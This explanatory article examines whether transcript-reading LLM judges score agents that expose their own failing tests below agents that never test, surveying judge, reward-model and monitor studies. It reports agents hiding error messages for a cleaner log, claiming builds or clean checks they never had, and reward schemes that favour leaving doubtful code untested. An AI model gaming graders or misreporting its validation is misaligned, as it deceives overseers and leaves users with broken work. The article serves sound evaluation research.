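# Do language-model judges that read an agent's transcript penalise failures the agent found more than failures it never looked for?

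## What a transcript-reading judge does, and what the claim says

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run a command, edit a file or query a database, then read the result and choose its next step. Agents now complete more runs than people can read, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade the runs. The judge reads a record of what the agent did and returns a score.

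Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that parses dates. The agent's new version rejects 29 February 2024 because it gives February only 28 days in every year. If the agent tests that date, an error appears in the transcript, where the judge can read it. If the agent never tests it, the code is just as wrong, but the transcript shows no error. The claim is that judges therefore score agents that find their own failures below agents that never look for them.

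### From record to score

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript, or trajectory, as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including messages, tool calls, their results and the model's reasoning. It defines the outcome separately, as the state of the environment when the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the date parser, the outcome is the code and what it does with 29 February. The transcript shows only the parts of the outcome that the agent's own steps revealed.

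You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic judge as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the item being evaluated (in this case, a trajectory), *C* is anything else the developer gives the judge, and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge receives only *x* and *C*.

*C* can be very short. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, contains only the task instruction, the trajectory and five guidelines, including one to look for errors, inconsistencies or failures in the execution. The judge explains its reasoning and then prints TRUE or FALSE. Other developers add a rubric, the written criteria for scoring. In the agentic-coding template from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the judge receives the list of tools, the messages and a set of checks, and returns success or fail on each check with a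 short reason. An agent fails a check if it broke the requirement or did not follow it when it applied. An agent can therefore fail because of an omission, provided that somebody wrote a check for it.

The rubric in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, has five pass/fail criteria and treats tool results and database changes as trusted evidence. The judge must check every tool result for signs of error and count the successful tool calls instead of relying on the agent's summary. These instructions are sensible for catching an agent that overstates its work, but they treat the date-parser runs unevenly, because a failed leap-day test is a sign of error and a run without that test has no such sign for the judge to find.

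People write many rubrics by hand. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) describes a training system, ATLAS, in which GPT-5 writes a rubric once for each task from the task description and the available tools, before any agent has attempted the task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that starts from trajectories whose true outcome is known and searches for rubric wording that brings the judge's verdicts closer to the truth. The paper uses the term "false pass" for a failed trajectory that the judge scores as a success.

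A judge may output a single verdict, a verdict on each criterion, or a grade on a scale. Some also output a confidence level. A score between 0 and 1 can often be read as the judge's probability that the run succeeded, as in the numerical examples below.

### What different judges can see

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds. One judge reads the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and another reads the full sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results. An agent that refunds the right amount without first checking eligibility can send the customer the same reply as an agent that checked, so only the judge with the full sequence can see that the check is missing.

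A reply-only judge sees the request and the agent's final report, which is its closing message about what it did. A transcript-reading judge sees the full record. Neither runs anything. In the date parser example, a reply-only judge learns whether the agent tested 29 February only if the report mentions it. If the agent ran the test, a transcript-reading judge sees the command and the error it produced.

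A tool-using judge can open the file, call the function with the date 29 February 2024 and read the result, whether or not the agent did so. A survey by You and colleagues places such judges in a wider class called agent-as-a-judge. To qualify, an evaluator must have at least one step in which it obtains evidence, carries out a targeted check or reassesses a judgment in light of another check's findings. Panels of models that criticise one another's findings also qualify, but a panel without tools still has only the supplied record of the run. The survey favours active judges because the decisive facts about an agent's work (the files, the database records, the results of running the code) may be missing from the log, as a leap-year bug would be if nobody triggered it. One obvious remedy is to let the judge run the test.

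The claim mainly concerns judges that read transcripts. They see enough to find a failure the agent found, but they can find one it missed only by reading the code closely. If the edit appears in the transcript, a careful judge could notice the fixed 28 days.

### What the scores are for

A judge's score matters most when something acts on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For coding agents the usual reward comes from running a test suite on the finished code. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, add a rubric score to it. Their system generates a rubric for each software issue, and a reward model, trained on another model's preferences between trajectories, scores the completed run:

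$$s(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, q_k(\tau)$$

*τ* is the trajectory, *q<sub>k</sub>* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the run meets criterion *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. With made-up weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a run that meets the first and last criteria fully and the middle one by half scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. The criteria include editing the right functions and staying within a reasonable number of steps. Under the discipline criterion, the agent should locate the fault, edit and then verify, but should avoid repeated validation that makes no progress.

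Han and colleagues combine this score with the test result. A run that fails the tests gets a reward of (1 − *γ*)*s*, and a run that passes gets *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*s*, where *γ* lies between one half and 1. If *γ* is 0.7, no failing run can get more than 0.3 and no passing run less than 0.7, so even a bad judge cannot rank a failing run above a passing one. But two runs that end in identical code get the same test result, so any difference in their rewards comes from the rubric score. ATLAS has no such floor for passing runs, because the judge's scores on the rubric criteria make up the whole reward.

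Judges also choose among finished runs. A developer lets an agent attempt a task several times and submits the attempt that the judge rates highest. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, have a judge read two trajectories side by side and rate each for correctness on a 20-point scale. They don't take the single most likely rating. They take the probability that the model assigns to every rating and compute the average, so a judge that puts 60% on 18 and 40% on 12 gives 15.6. For one reading under one criterion, the score is therefore

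$$r = \sum_{g=1}^{20} g \, P(g)$$

where *P*(*g*) is the probability that the model gives to rating *g*. The trajectory's final score is the plain average of *r* over all the criteria and all the repeated readings. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks done at a computer's command line, Kwok and colleagues drew five attempts per task from GPT-5.5. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the judge's pick 86.5%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%. So the method works, at least on that benchmark. One of its three criteria for code, though, is whether the trajectory is free of failure signals in logs and tool outputs. Read literally, an agent that never runs a test has an easy time meeting it, and an agent that ran a failing test and then fixed the bug does not meet it at all.

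In a benchmark, the judge's score is the published result. *MyPCBench* (2026), which covers agents that operate a personal computer, runs the judge once for each rubric item. The judge receives the task, the item, the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot in order, and returns success or failure. The weighted items add up to the task's score, and readers compare agents by their average score across tasks.

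Developers do not need a judge to tell them whether code works if they have a good test suite. According to Anthropic, coding evaluations usually use unit tests to check correctness and a model with a rubric to assess overall quality. How the judge treats tests matters more for work that has no such suite and for the parts of a program that the suite misses.

### Four runs of the same task

The date parser can now serve to fix the terms. The relevant test is a call to the function with 29 February 2024.

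| Run | What the agent does | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Rewrites the function and never tries a leap day | Rejects 29 February |
| Failed-test | Rewrites the function, runs the leap-day test, sees it fail and leaves the code alone | Rejects 29 February |
| Repaired | Runs the test, sees it fail, corrects the rule for February, runs the test again and sees it pass | Accepts 29 February |
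| Passed | Writes the correct rule at the outset, runs the test and sees it pass | Accepts 29 February |

The untested and failed-test runs end with identical code. The repaired and passed runs also end with the same code as each other. A run is untested if it lacks the one test that would have exposed the bug. The agent may well have run other tests, such as tests on ordinary dates, and seen them all pass.

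Let *S* be the judge's score, *w* the defective code and *w′* the correct code. The revealed-failure penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{untested}, w] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{failed-test}, w]$$

and the repair penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{passed}, w'] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{repaired}, w']$$

The 𝔼 is the average over repeated scoring, since a judge may give the same trajectory different scores on different readings. If a judge gives the untested run 0.70 on average and the failed-test run 0.05, the revealed-failure penalty is 0.65. Either penalty can be zero or negative. A judge might well score the failed-test run higher if it marks agents down for skipping obvious tests or credits them for admitting a known fault.

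The comparison must hold the final work fixed. In an ordinary batch of runs, those with failed tests in the transcript will tend to contain worse code and come from harder tasks, so a judge should score them lower on average. A difference in score reflects what the agent revealed about the code only when the code is the same. The definitions still let the final report vary. A run with a failed test can end with "leap days still fail" or "all done", and any effect of that choice has to be separated from the effect of the failed test itself.

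### When a lower score is accurate

A failed test is evidence of a defect, so a judge that sees one in the transcript should lower its estimate of the code. A revealed-failure penalty alone therefore doesn't show that the judge treats failures unfairly.

An example from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, makes the structure clear, though their evaluators are people and their argument is theoretical. An agent installs software while a person compares logs of its attempts, and those comparisons supply the training reward. In both attempts the installation hits an error. In one the agent sends the error message to a place where the system discards it, and the person, seeing a cleaner log, prefers that attempt. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value:

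$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

*G* is what the run is worth, and *G*<sub>obs</sub> is what the evaluator expects it to be worth given what is visible. The same arithmetic applies to the untested date-parser run, although the agent there hides nothing, since no error message ever existed. If a grade of 1 means working code, both defective runs are worth 0. A judge that gives the untested run 0.70 and the failed-test run 0.05 therefore overestimates them by those amounts. The penalty of 0.65 is the difference between the two overestimates, and nearly all of the total error is in the untested run.

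Even the 0.70 may be reasonable. If 70 of every 100 untested runs that look like this one contain working code, then 0.70 is the best available estimate, and the judge was unlucky in this case. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would on average judge the value of that behaviour correctly, though they regard such an evaluator as unrealistic. If only 40 of the 100 work, a score of 0.70 is too high by 0.30, because the judge has treated the absence of a visible failure as stronger evidence of working code than it is. The remedy would be to lower the score for the untested run and leave the score for the run with the failed test unchanged.

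The judge can also score the failed-test transcript too low. Suppose the user's request covered a dozen date formats and the leap-day bug spoils only a small part of the job. A fair partial grade would be 0.60, but the judge gives 0.20 because an error message is the most striking thing in the transcript. Or the test may be wrong because it requires the parser to accept 29 February 2023, which is not a real date. We can't tell these cases apart by the size of the penalty. To do that, we need some knowledge of how often untested work turns out to be sound and how much the defect matters to the task. Even a penalty that accurately reflects the evidence may encourage an agent not to look for failures once the scores are used as training rewards.

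The repair penalty is harder to justify by the evidence. The repaired and passed runs end with the same correct code and the same passing test, so the evidence for both is equally strong on the point the test covers. A developer may still want to grade the process as well as the product, as Han and colleagues do when they favour runs that stay within a step budget, and the repaired run did take longer. An early mistake may also be a sign of others that no test has covered. A judge could be right to lower the score for either reason, but lowering it merely because the word "failed" appears in the log is a mistake when the finished work is sound.

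## How judges treat a check that was never run

If an agent never tests its work, the transcript contains no error message, but it still lists every step the agent took. A judge that looks for a particular test can detect that the agent skipped it. Whether judges do so is easiest to measure in settings such as customer support, where a written procedure specifies in advance which checks an agent must run.

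### A refund without the eligibility check

Mohammadi gave the simulated support desk seven tools. Four look up the customer, the order, the refund policy and the customer's eligibility. The other three issue a refund, escalate the case and send the reply. A written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before issuing a refund and to refund exactly the amount that the check authorises. The refund tool does not enforce this procedure, so an agent can issue a refund without checking eligibility and still finish the job.

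A script that follows the procedure produces the correct runs. A second program changes one step of a correct run and replays the altered sequence in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results after the change are genuine. The original run is called the "clean parent" of the faulty one. Because the program inserted the fault, Mohammadi knows which runs are faulty without human labellers. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

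The skipped eligibility check is the fault closest to an untested run. The program deletes that call and refunds the full order total. In 25 of the 50 runs, the customer was entitled to the full amount, so the refund is correct even though the agent never confirmed it. In the other 25, a restocking fee applied, so the agent refunds too much. The closing reply to the customer matches the clean parent's word for word.

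### Why a high detection rate can mean nothing

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. A reply-only judge, the open model Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, flagged 37 of the 50 runs with a skipped check, a recall of 74%. It cannot have detected the skipped checks, because it received exactly the same text for those runs as for their clean parents. Its recall was high because it objected to many refund replies. Skipped checks occur only in two scenarios, full-price refunds and refunds with a restocking fee, and the judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs in the first and 10 of 17 in the second.

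Paired discrimination removes this illusion by comparing each faulty run with its own parent:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^{0})\right)$$

Here *τ<sub>i</sub>* is a faulty run, *τ<sub>i</sub>*<sup>0</sup> is its clean parent, and *ŷ* is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 otherwise. A judge that flags 40 of 50 faulty runs and 30 of their 50 parents has a recall of 80% but a paired discrimination of +0.20. A judge that flags every faulty run and no parent gets +1.00.

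Four of the six faults leave the reply unchanged. On these four, the reply-only judge's paired discrimination was zero, although its recall ranged from 34% to 76%. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero. Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the overall recall still overstates this judge's discrimination. It gives 0.28 (61% minus 33%), while pairing gives 0.16, because the faults are concentrated in the scenarios where the judge flags clean replies most often.

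A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, failed in a different way. It read the full transcripts and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its 99% recall alone would make it look like the best judge in the study, but its paired discrimination was about zero. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it was picking up something about the faults even though its verdicts were useless.

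### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

Given the full transcript and told to check each step, the 14B model flagged all 200 faulty runs whose reply was unchanged, including all 50 with a skipped eligibility check. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs. This is about as clear a result as the design can produce, but 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only one run in twenty were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be false.

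The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they could see. The reply-only prompt told the model to report a fault only if the reply itself gave a reason to, and added that not seeing the steps is no evidence of failure. This is fair for that judge, since a step it can't see may well have happened, but a tool call missing from a full transcript did not happen.

Mohammadi therefore tested two prompts, one asking only about the reply and one telling the judge to check each step, with the reply alone and with the full transcript. When the judge read only the reply, the instruction to check each step made no difference for unchanged replies, and paired discrimination stayed at about zero. When the judge read the full transcript, paired discrimination was +0.69 with the first prompt and +1.00 with the second. The table shows how many of 50 faulty runs the judge flagged with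 each prompt when it read the full transcript. The judge flagged none of 141 clean runs with either prompt.

| Fault | Full transcript, asked about the reply | Full transcript, told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 | 50 |
| Eligibility check done, then wrong amount refunded | 50 | 50 |
| Policy requested for an invented product | 32 | 50 |
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 6 | 50 |
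| Run stopped early | 47 | 44 |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 13 | 9 |

The first four rows are the faults that leave the reply unchanged. The judge raised 138 flags out of a possible 200 for them, which gives the +0.69. All the missed flags were for the invented product and the repeated lookup. The judge caught every skipped eligibility check even when the prompt asked about something else, including in the 25 runs where the refund was correct. The judge could therefore detect a missing check here, and a judge can mark an agent down for an omission even when the outcome is correct.

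The first two rows also come close to comparing an untested run with a failed-test run. Where a restocking fee applies, an agent that skips the check refunds the full total without asking how much it may refund. An agent with the second fault asks, receives a lower figure and refunds the full total anyway. The customer gets the same money and the same reply in both cases. The judge flagged all 25 of the overpayments without a check and all 50 of the overpayments that contradicted one, so the revealed-failure penalty, measured in flags, is zero. This is at most a hint, because both rates are at their maximum and a yes-or-no verdict can't show whether the judge thought one run was worse. The reply also states the authorised amount, which does not match the refund, so the judge had a second reason to flag either run.

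### The procedure did much of the work

Every prompt in the study contained the procedure, and the list of possible faults gave "refunding without confirming eligibility" as an example. The judge had to compare a short run with a list that named the missing step, so it did not have to work out that an eligibility check was a good idea. The *AJ-Bench* prompt, by contrast, has no guideline about checks the agent never ran.

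The invented promises are also a case of missing evidence, and they suggest what happens when the rule is less specific. The procedure told the agent to assert only what its observations support, so a judge had to notice that nothing in the transcript supported a given sentence, such as one about a cancelled subscription. The step-checking judge flagged a promised voucher all 8 times but flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs.

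The step-checking judge caught a smaller share of early stops in runs that a script had not written. Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based checker failed 13, all of which had stopped too early. The judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the script had created. In the 7 runs it passed, the model had stopped after looking up the order and ended with a reply that read like a resolution. The same model was agent and judge here, which may have made the judge miss more.

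Of the 47 runs that the checker passed, 17 escalated the case without an eligibility check. The judge flagged only 4 of the 47, so it left at least 13 of those 17 unflagged. That may be correct, since the procedure requires the check before money moves and no money moved. The judge therefore treated a missing check as a fault where the rule clearly required one, but usually not where the rule was open to interpretation.

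The study covers one support desk and two small models from 2024. Larger judges may depend less on the procedure. But the runs were short and scripted, so the results may overstate how well any judge would handle a long, untidy run.

### Asking whether anything is missing

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges without such a list. The judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and looked for errors in a clinical note about it. The researchers made a faulty copy of each note they had verified by removing a fact, such as a drug allergy, or by adding or altering one. The evaluation set has 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

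Fox and colleagues also use the term paired discrimination, but they measure it as a win rate. A pair counts as 1 if the judge scores the faulty note below its twin, as one half if it scores them the same, and as 0 if it scores the faulty note higher. Chance is therefore 0.5 on their scale and 0 on Mohammadi's. For a judge that gives only a yes or a no, the conversion is

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$$

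Across eight judge designs, the win rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts. One design gives a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the note is both faithful and complete. Its win rates of 0.792 for added or altered facts and 0.539 for missing facts convert to about +0.58 and +0.08.

This judge's prompt asked whether anything important was missing. Without that question, the same design flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the complete notes. With the question, the figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%, so it mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, complete or not. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to, so an open question about missing content gives it nothing to check.

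Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. A version that did this in separate calls flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure and let it reason before answering flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission.

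The list has to be selective. A crude version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes as missing something, because no real note includes everything. A coding judge with a list of sixty conceivable tests would likewise find something missing from nearly every run, and the untested date parser would not stand out.

These figures are for clinical notes, and the eight simple designs used one GPT-family model with no allowance for reasoning. When the researchers ran two of the designs on a Gemini-family model, one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones, though that model also reasoned before answering. The lead author works at Composo, whose own judge is among those tested. Even so, the contrast with the support desk makes sense, because asking "did the agent call the parser with 29 February?" is like checking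 a named step, while asking "did the agent miss any important test?" is like asking whether a note is complete. The judge has to come up with the leap-day test itself before it can notice that the agent didn't run it.

### What judges of coding agents notice

Judges sometimes point out missing tests, even though open-ended coding work rarely comes with a full list of required ones. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.4 to review transcripts of coding agents working on Java tasks. The model scores each run on five dimensions and writes a review that cites evidence from the transcript. One dimension covers avoidable failures of behaviour and explicitly includes missing validation, so this judge has at least a general reminder to look for it.

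Their published report on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview covers 32 runs. In 13 of the reviews on that dimension, the judge objected that the agent's validation was overstated or impossible to verify. Some of these agents had seen a check fail and reported it as clean. In three reviews, the agent had claimed that the code compiled or built when it had only an ambiguous log or had run no build. The judge also objected when agents ran a few targeted tests although the user had asked for a full build.

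In a comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, the reviews more often marked GPT-5.5 down for missing tests that its changes affected, or for tests that did not cover the branches of code it had changed. The date parser has a very similar problem. The agent rewrote the branch for February, and none of its tests reach the case that fails.

A current judge of coding agents can notice a missing test and lower the score for it, but how often it does so is unknown. Podivilov and colleagues do not report how many untested runs the judge left without comment, or how often it complained about runs with adequate tests. They have not published a study of how well the judge agrees with people, and they base their confidence in it partly on small informal comparisons. Many of the omissions it caught also came with a cue, because the user had requested a particular check or the agent had claimed a result.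 The judge would have neither cue if an agent rewrote the parser, tested it on a few ordinary dates and said only that the rewrite was finished.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test that could measure more directly whether a judge notices a missing step. The test removes one intermediate step from a correct agent run and asks the judge to choose between the two versions. However, the published results cover only text responses.

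A judge may give an untested run less credit even if it doesn't mention the missing tests. In the same Gemini report, the judge found 11 of the 32 end results fit for purpose, typically those where the change was narrow and targeted tests had passed. An agent that skips its tests can't earn credit for passing them. The *AgentLens* scores don't separate this loss from the loss for running a test that fails, so they can't be used to tell which is larger.

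### A stronger judge can't read a result that isn't there

A developer might hope that a more capable judge would make up for the missing test. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested a similar idea on text tasks in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, the same answers with and without the source material that the answers had to be consistent with.

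In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims with known labels, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The researchers work at a company, Hosho, and most of their numerical predictions from theory failed, but this result comes from the measurements.

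The lesson only partly applies to agent runs. A stronger judge may well find the date parser's bug by reading the code. But if the answer depends on something outside the transcript, such as how a remote service responds to a malformed request, a stronger judge has no more evidence than a weaker one and can at best say that the agent should have checked.

### A gate that counted only the checks that ran

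A judge that cannot tell whether work is sound can go wrong by treating a missing result as a pass, as an ordinary software failure shows. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate that was supposed to block a faulty release by running checks on a system that detects certain conditions in stored sensor data. One database was not ready, and every check that needed it stopped with an error. Neither of the two checks in one part of the gate ran, and only six of eight ran in another. The gate still reported a pass after 48 seconds, and builds kept passing in this state for about two weeks.

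The gate's decision rule had two parts, and both ignored checks that had failed to run. The first counted violations among the checks that had produced a result and passed if there were none. The second combined the available results into a single answer and blocked the release only if that answer was "false". With no results, the first part counted zero violations and the second produced a special value meaning "no answer", which is not "false", so both parts passed.

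If *N* is the number of checks the gate should run, *n* the number that produced a result and *v* the number of violations among those, the original rule amounts to

$$\text{pass if } v = 0$$

and the repaired rule to

$$\text{pass if } v = 0 \text{ and } n = N$$

For the part with two checks, *N* was 2 while *n* and *v* were both 0. The first rule accepts this and the second rejects it. In the repair, Jeon took *N* from the check definitions and added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed on the same six of eight checks that had been passing for two weeks.

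Jeon's account concerns one anonymised system, and its gate was a script. But a judge told to look for signs of failure can end up applying the same rule, and would do so if it took Kwok and colleagues' criterion about failure signals literally. The repair is harder to copy, because the gate could count *N* from a list, whereas a judge of open-ended coding work usually has to decide for itself which tests the agent should have run.

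Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, makes it a design principle that missing evidence is not a verified negative. A system that cannot reach the outage database has not shown that there was no outage. Song's proposed method distinguishes between searches that found nothing, searches that failed, and results that are out of date, and it allows a verdict of "indeterminate" as well as pass and fail. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives its transcript-reading judge a similar option, "inconclusive", for cases such as a conversation that never reached a necessary earlier step. This would be an accurate verdict for the untested date parser, at least if the judge can't tell from the code whether the parser works.

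A third verdict still needs a numerical value to count towards a score. Under Song's method, an indeterminate result counts as a failure for safety rules and for rules about when to withhold a conclusion. For quality rules, the team leaves it out of the average and reports it separately. Suppose an agent writes ten functions, of which six work and four don't. If it tests all ten, it scores 6 out of 10. If it tests only the six that work and the other four are left out as indeterminate, it scores 6 out of 6. A person who looked at the separate count would notice the four untested functions, but training on the average alone would reward the agent for leaving doubtful functions untested. Counting indeterminate results as failures removes that advantage but also fails some untested code that works.

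## How judges treat a test that was run and failed

If an agent has run the leap-day test and seen it fail, the judge doesn't have to come up with the test. It still has to decide how much the error matters, which should depend on whether the agent fixed the bug.

### No direct test so far

Two experiments would measure this directly. One would compare a judge's scores for the same agent run with and without the output of a failing test. The other would compare its scores for runs that succeed at once and runs that go wrong, recover and end with the same code. Searches of recent preprints found neither experiment, though one may exist elsewhere or under a name the searches missed.

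The evidence on both questions is indirect. Mohammadi's support desk comes close to addressing the first, because each faulty run differs from its clean parent by one step. But every fault there changes something the agent did, such as the amount it refunded or where it stopped, and none changes only the result that came back. KC comes closer to addressing the second. It lists nine ways to alter a correct agent run, one of which pads it with extra steps. A padded run takes longer over the same job, as a repaired run does, but it contains no error.

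### A judge that passed nearly every run

The largest set of verdicts concerns coding agents. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) used a public collection of runs in which one open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, tried to resolve issues in software repositories. They set aside 43,445 runs to test their judge, of which 28,741 had already passed unit tests and 14,704 had failed them. The judge, a smaller open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, read each transcript once and predicted whether the run had passed.

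Before any further training, the judge returned the verdict "failed" only 68 times. It was right in 51 of those cases, so it caught 51 of the 14,704 failed runs, or 0.35%. Its accuracy of 57% makes it look better than it was. According to the published counts, the judge called 85.4% of the successful runs successful, and it also called 85.4% of the failed runs successful. Nearly all the other answers contained no verdict in the required format. (Hu and Chong put the share of such answers at 9.6%, although their counts imply about 14%.)

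They then trained the judge in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared a successful run with a failed run on the same issue and explained what had led to each result. The judge learned to write similar explanations for single runs. In the second stage, the judge saw many more runs, without explanations. It received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the unit test results and −1 when it did not.

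| Judge | Failed runs it called failed | Successful runs it called failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35% | 0.06% |
| After the first stage | 62% | 33% |
| After both stages | 64% | 15% |

The first stage made the judge far more likely to call a run a failure, and the second mainly reduced its false alarms. With both stages, the judge still missed 36% of the failed runs. Hu and Chong suggest this is because failures vary more than successes and some signs of failure are subtle.

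The study does not report how many of the failed runs contained a failing test that the agent had run. A run counts as failed whether the agent saw an error and ignored it or never found its bug. The judge is also a small model, and a stronger one may well detect more.

### Evidence in view, wrong verdict

A judge can be given the decisive lines of a transcript and still get the answer wrong. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested monitors, models that read an agent's work and flag decisions the user should check. One part of their benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions. In the sessions that call for a warning, the user later objected to a decision the agent had made, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor reads the session up to the objection and has to identify that decision.

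Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, using two other models to score the answers. One scorer counted 59, 57 and 55 failures respectively in 100 sessions, and the other counted 65 or 66 for each monitor. In all of these failures, the monitor's input contained the complete evidence. In the benchmark's other two parts, where a monitor must find the relevant code in a repository, 69% to 81% of failures came after the monitor had received the evidence. The researchers had also organised the material to make it easier to follow, so untidy transcripts are unlikely to fully explain the failures.

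In a separate test, the monitors only had to flag sessions containing anything the user should know about. Fifty sessions did and fifty did not. Given the raw sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of those with something to report and 88% of those without. Kimi K3 flagged 50% and 40%, and GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36%. Luna's 90% detection rate is misleading on its own, and paired discrimination exposes the problem, because Luna flagged sessions almost regardless of what they contained.

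A failed test should be easier to recognise than a questionable decision, since the output normally shows the failure, but its consequences can be harder to see. In one of the researchers' case studies, an agent's parallel processing stopped with a permission error, so the agent ran the jobs one at a time instead. It reported the switch but missed that the new code also changed the experiment's random numbers, which made the comparison with the earlier results unfair.

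Sun and colleagues built a review tool for the coding agent Codex. Certain events, including the failure of a tool the agent uses, trigger an extra review of whether the agent's changes need further checks or disclosure. The review tool also prompts a review of the results after the agent has carried out a plan, whether or not anything failed. An agent that runs into an error can therefore face one more review than an agent that doesn't. That seems a sensible use of attention, but the extra review may turn up further faults.

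Judges may also notice a defect and misjudge its importance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that read whole codebases and rated them from 1 to 5. One service kept reserving memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under heavy use. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 for robustness, whereas a human expert gave it 1. In another case, a user-interface component kept listening for events after the program removed it from the screen. The judge gave that code 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.

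A third codebase contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every data-parsing error. The judge also gave this codebase a 4 and described its error handling as defensive. It had evidently seen the relevant lines but mistook code that hides failures for code that protects against them. An agent that discarded the leap-day error might benefit from the same mistake.

The judges in Wahi's systems could also be too harsh. A contract clause contained an illegal three-year term and a stray semicolon. An agent reported the term as the main violation, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. A judge that passes work with serious defects can therefore still penalise a trivial one. An error message in a transcript could be a serious defect or a trivial one.

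Wahi tried to correct the leniency by rewriting the instructions with tighter definitions and limits on the score for particular defects. The judge then matched the reference scores exactly on 23 of 54 codebases, down from 25. The number rose to 28 when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The differences are small, and for 39 of the 54 codebases the reference scores came from a model tuned to match human ratings. This is a field report by one author on a judge that read finished code without the agent's transcript, so it provides some evidence about how judges weigh defects but little about how they weigh test output.

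### What leniency leaves open

A lenient judge can still have a large revealed-failure penalty. The penalty is a difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score makes a judge more lenient without changing the penalty. If a judge gives an untested run 4.5 out of 5 and a failed-test run 4.0, both scores are generous, but a developer who submits the higher-scoring run will submit the untested one.

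The detection rates have a similar gap. Let *p* be the share of failed runs in which the agent's own test displayed the failure. Let *d* be the share of those runs that the judge flags, and *h* the share of the other failed runs that it flags. The judge's overall detection rate is

$$r = p\,d + (1 - p)\,h$$

The trained judge of Hu and Chong has an *r* of 0.64. Suppose half of the failed runs displayed a failure. The judge may have flagged all of those and 28% of the others, or 64% of each group. Both give the same *r*, but the judge penalises visible failures more only in the first case. The runs also differ in their code, so even if we knew the gap between *d* and *h*, it would not equal the revealed-failure penalty.

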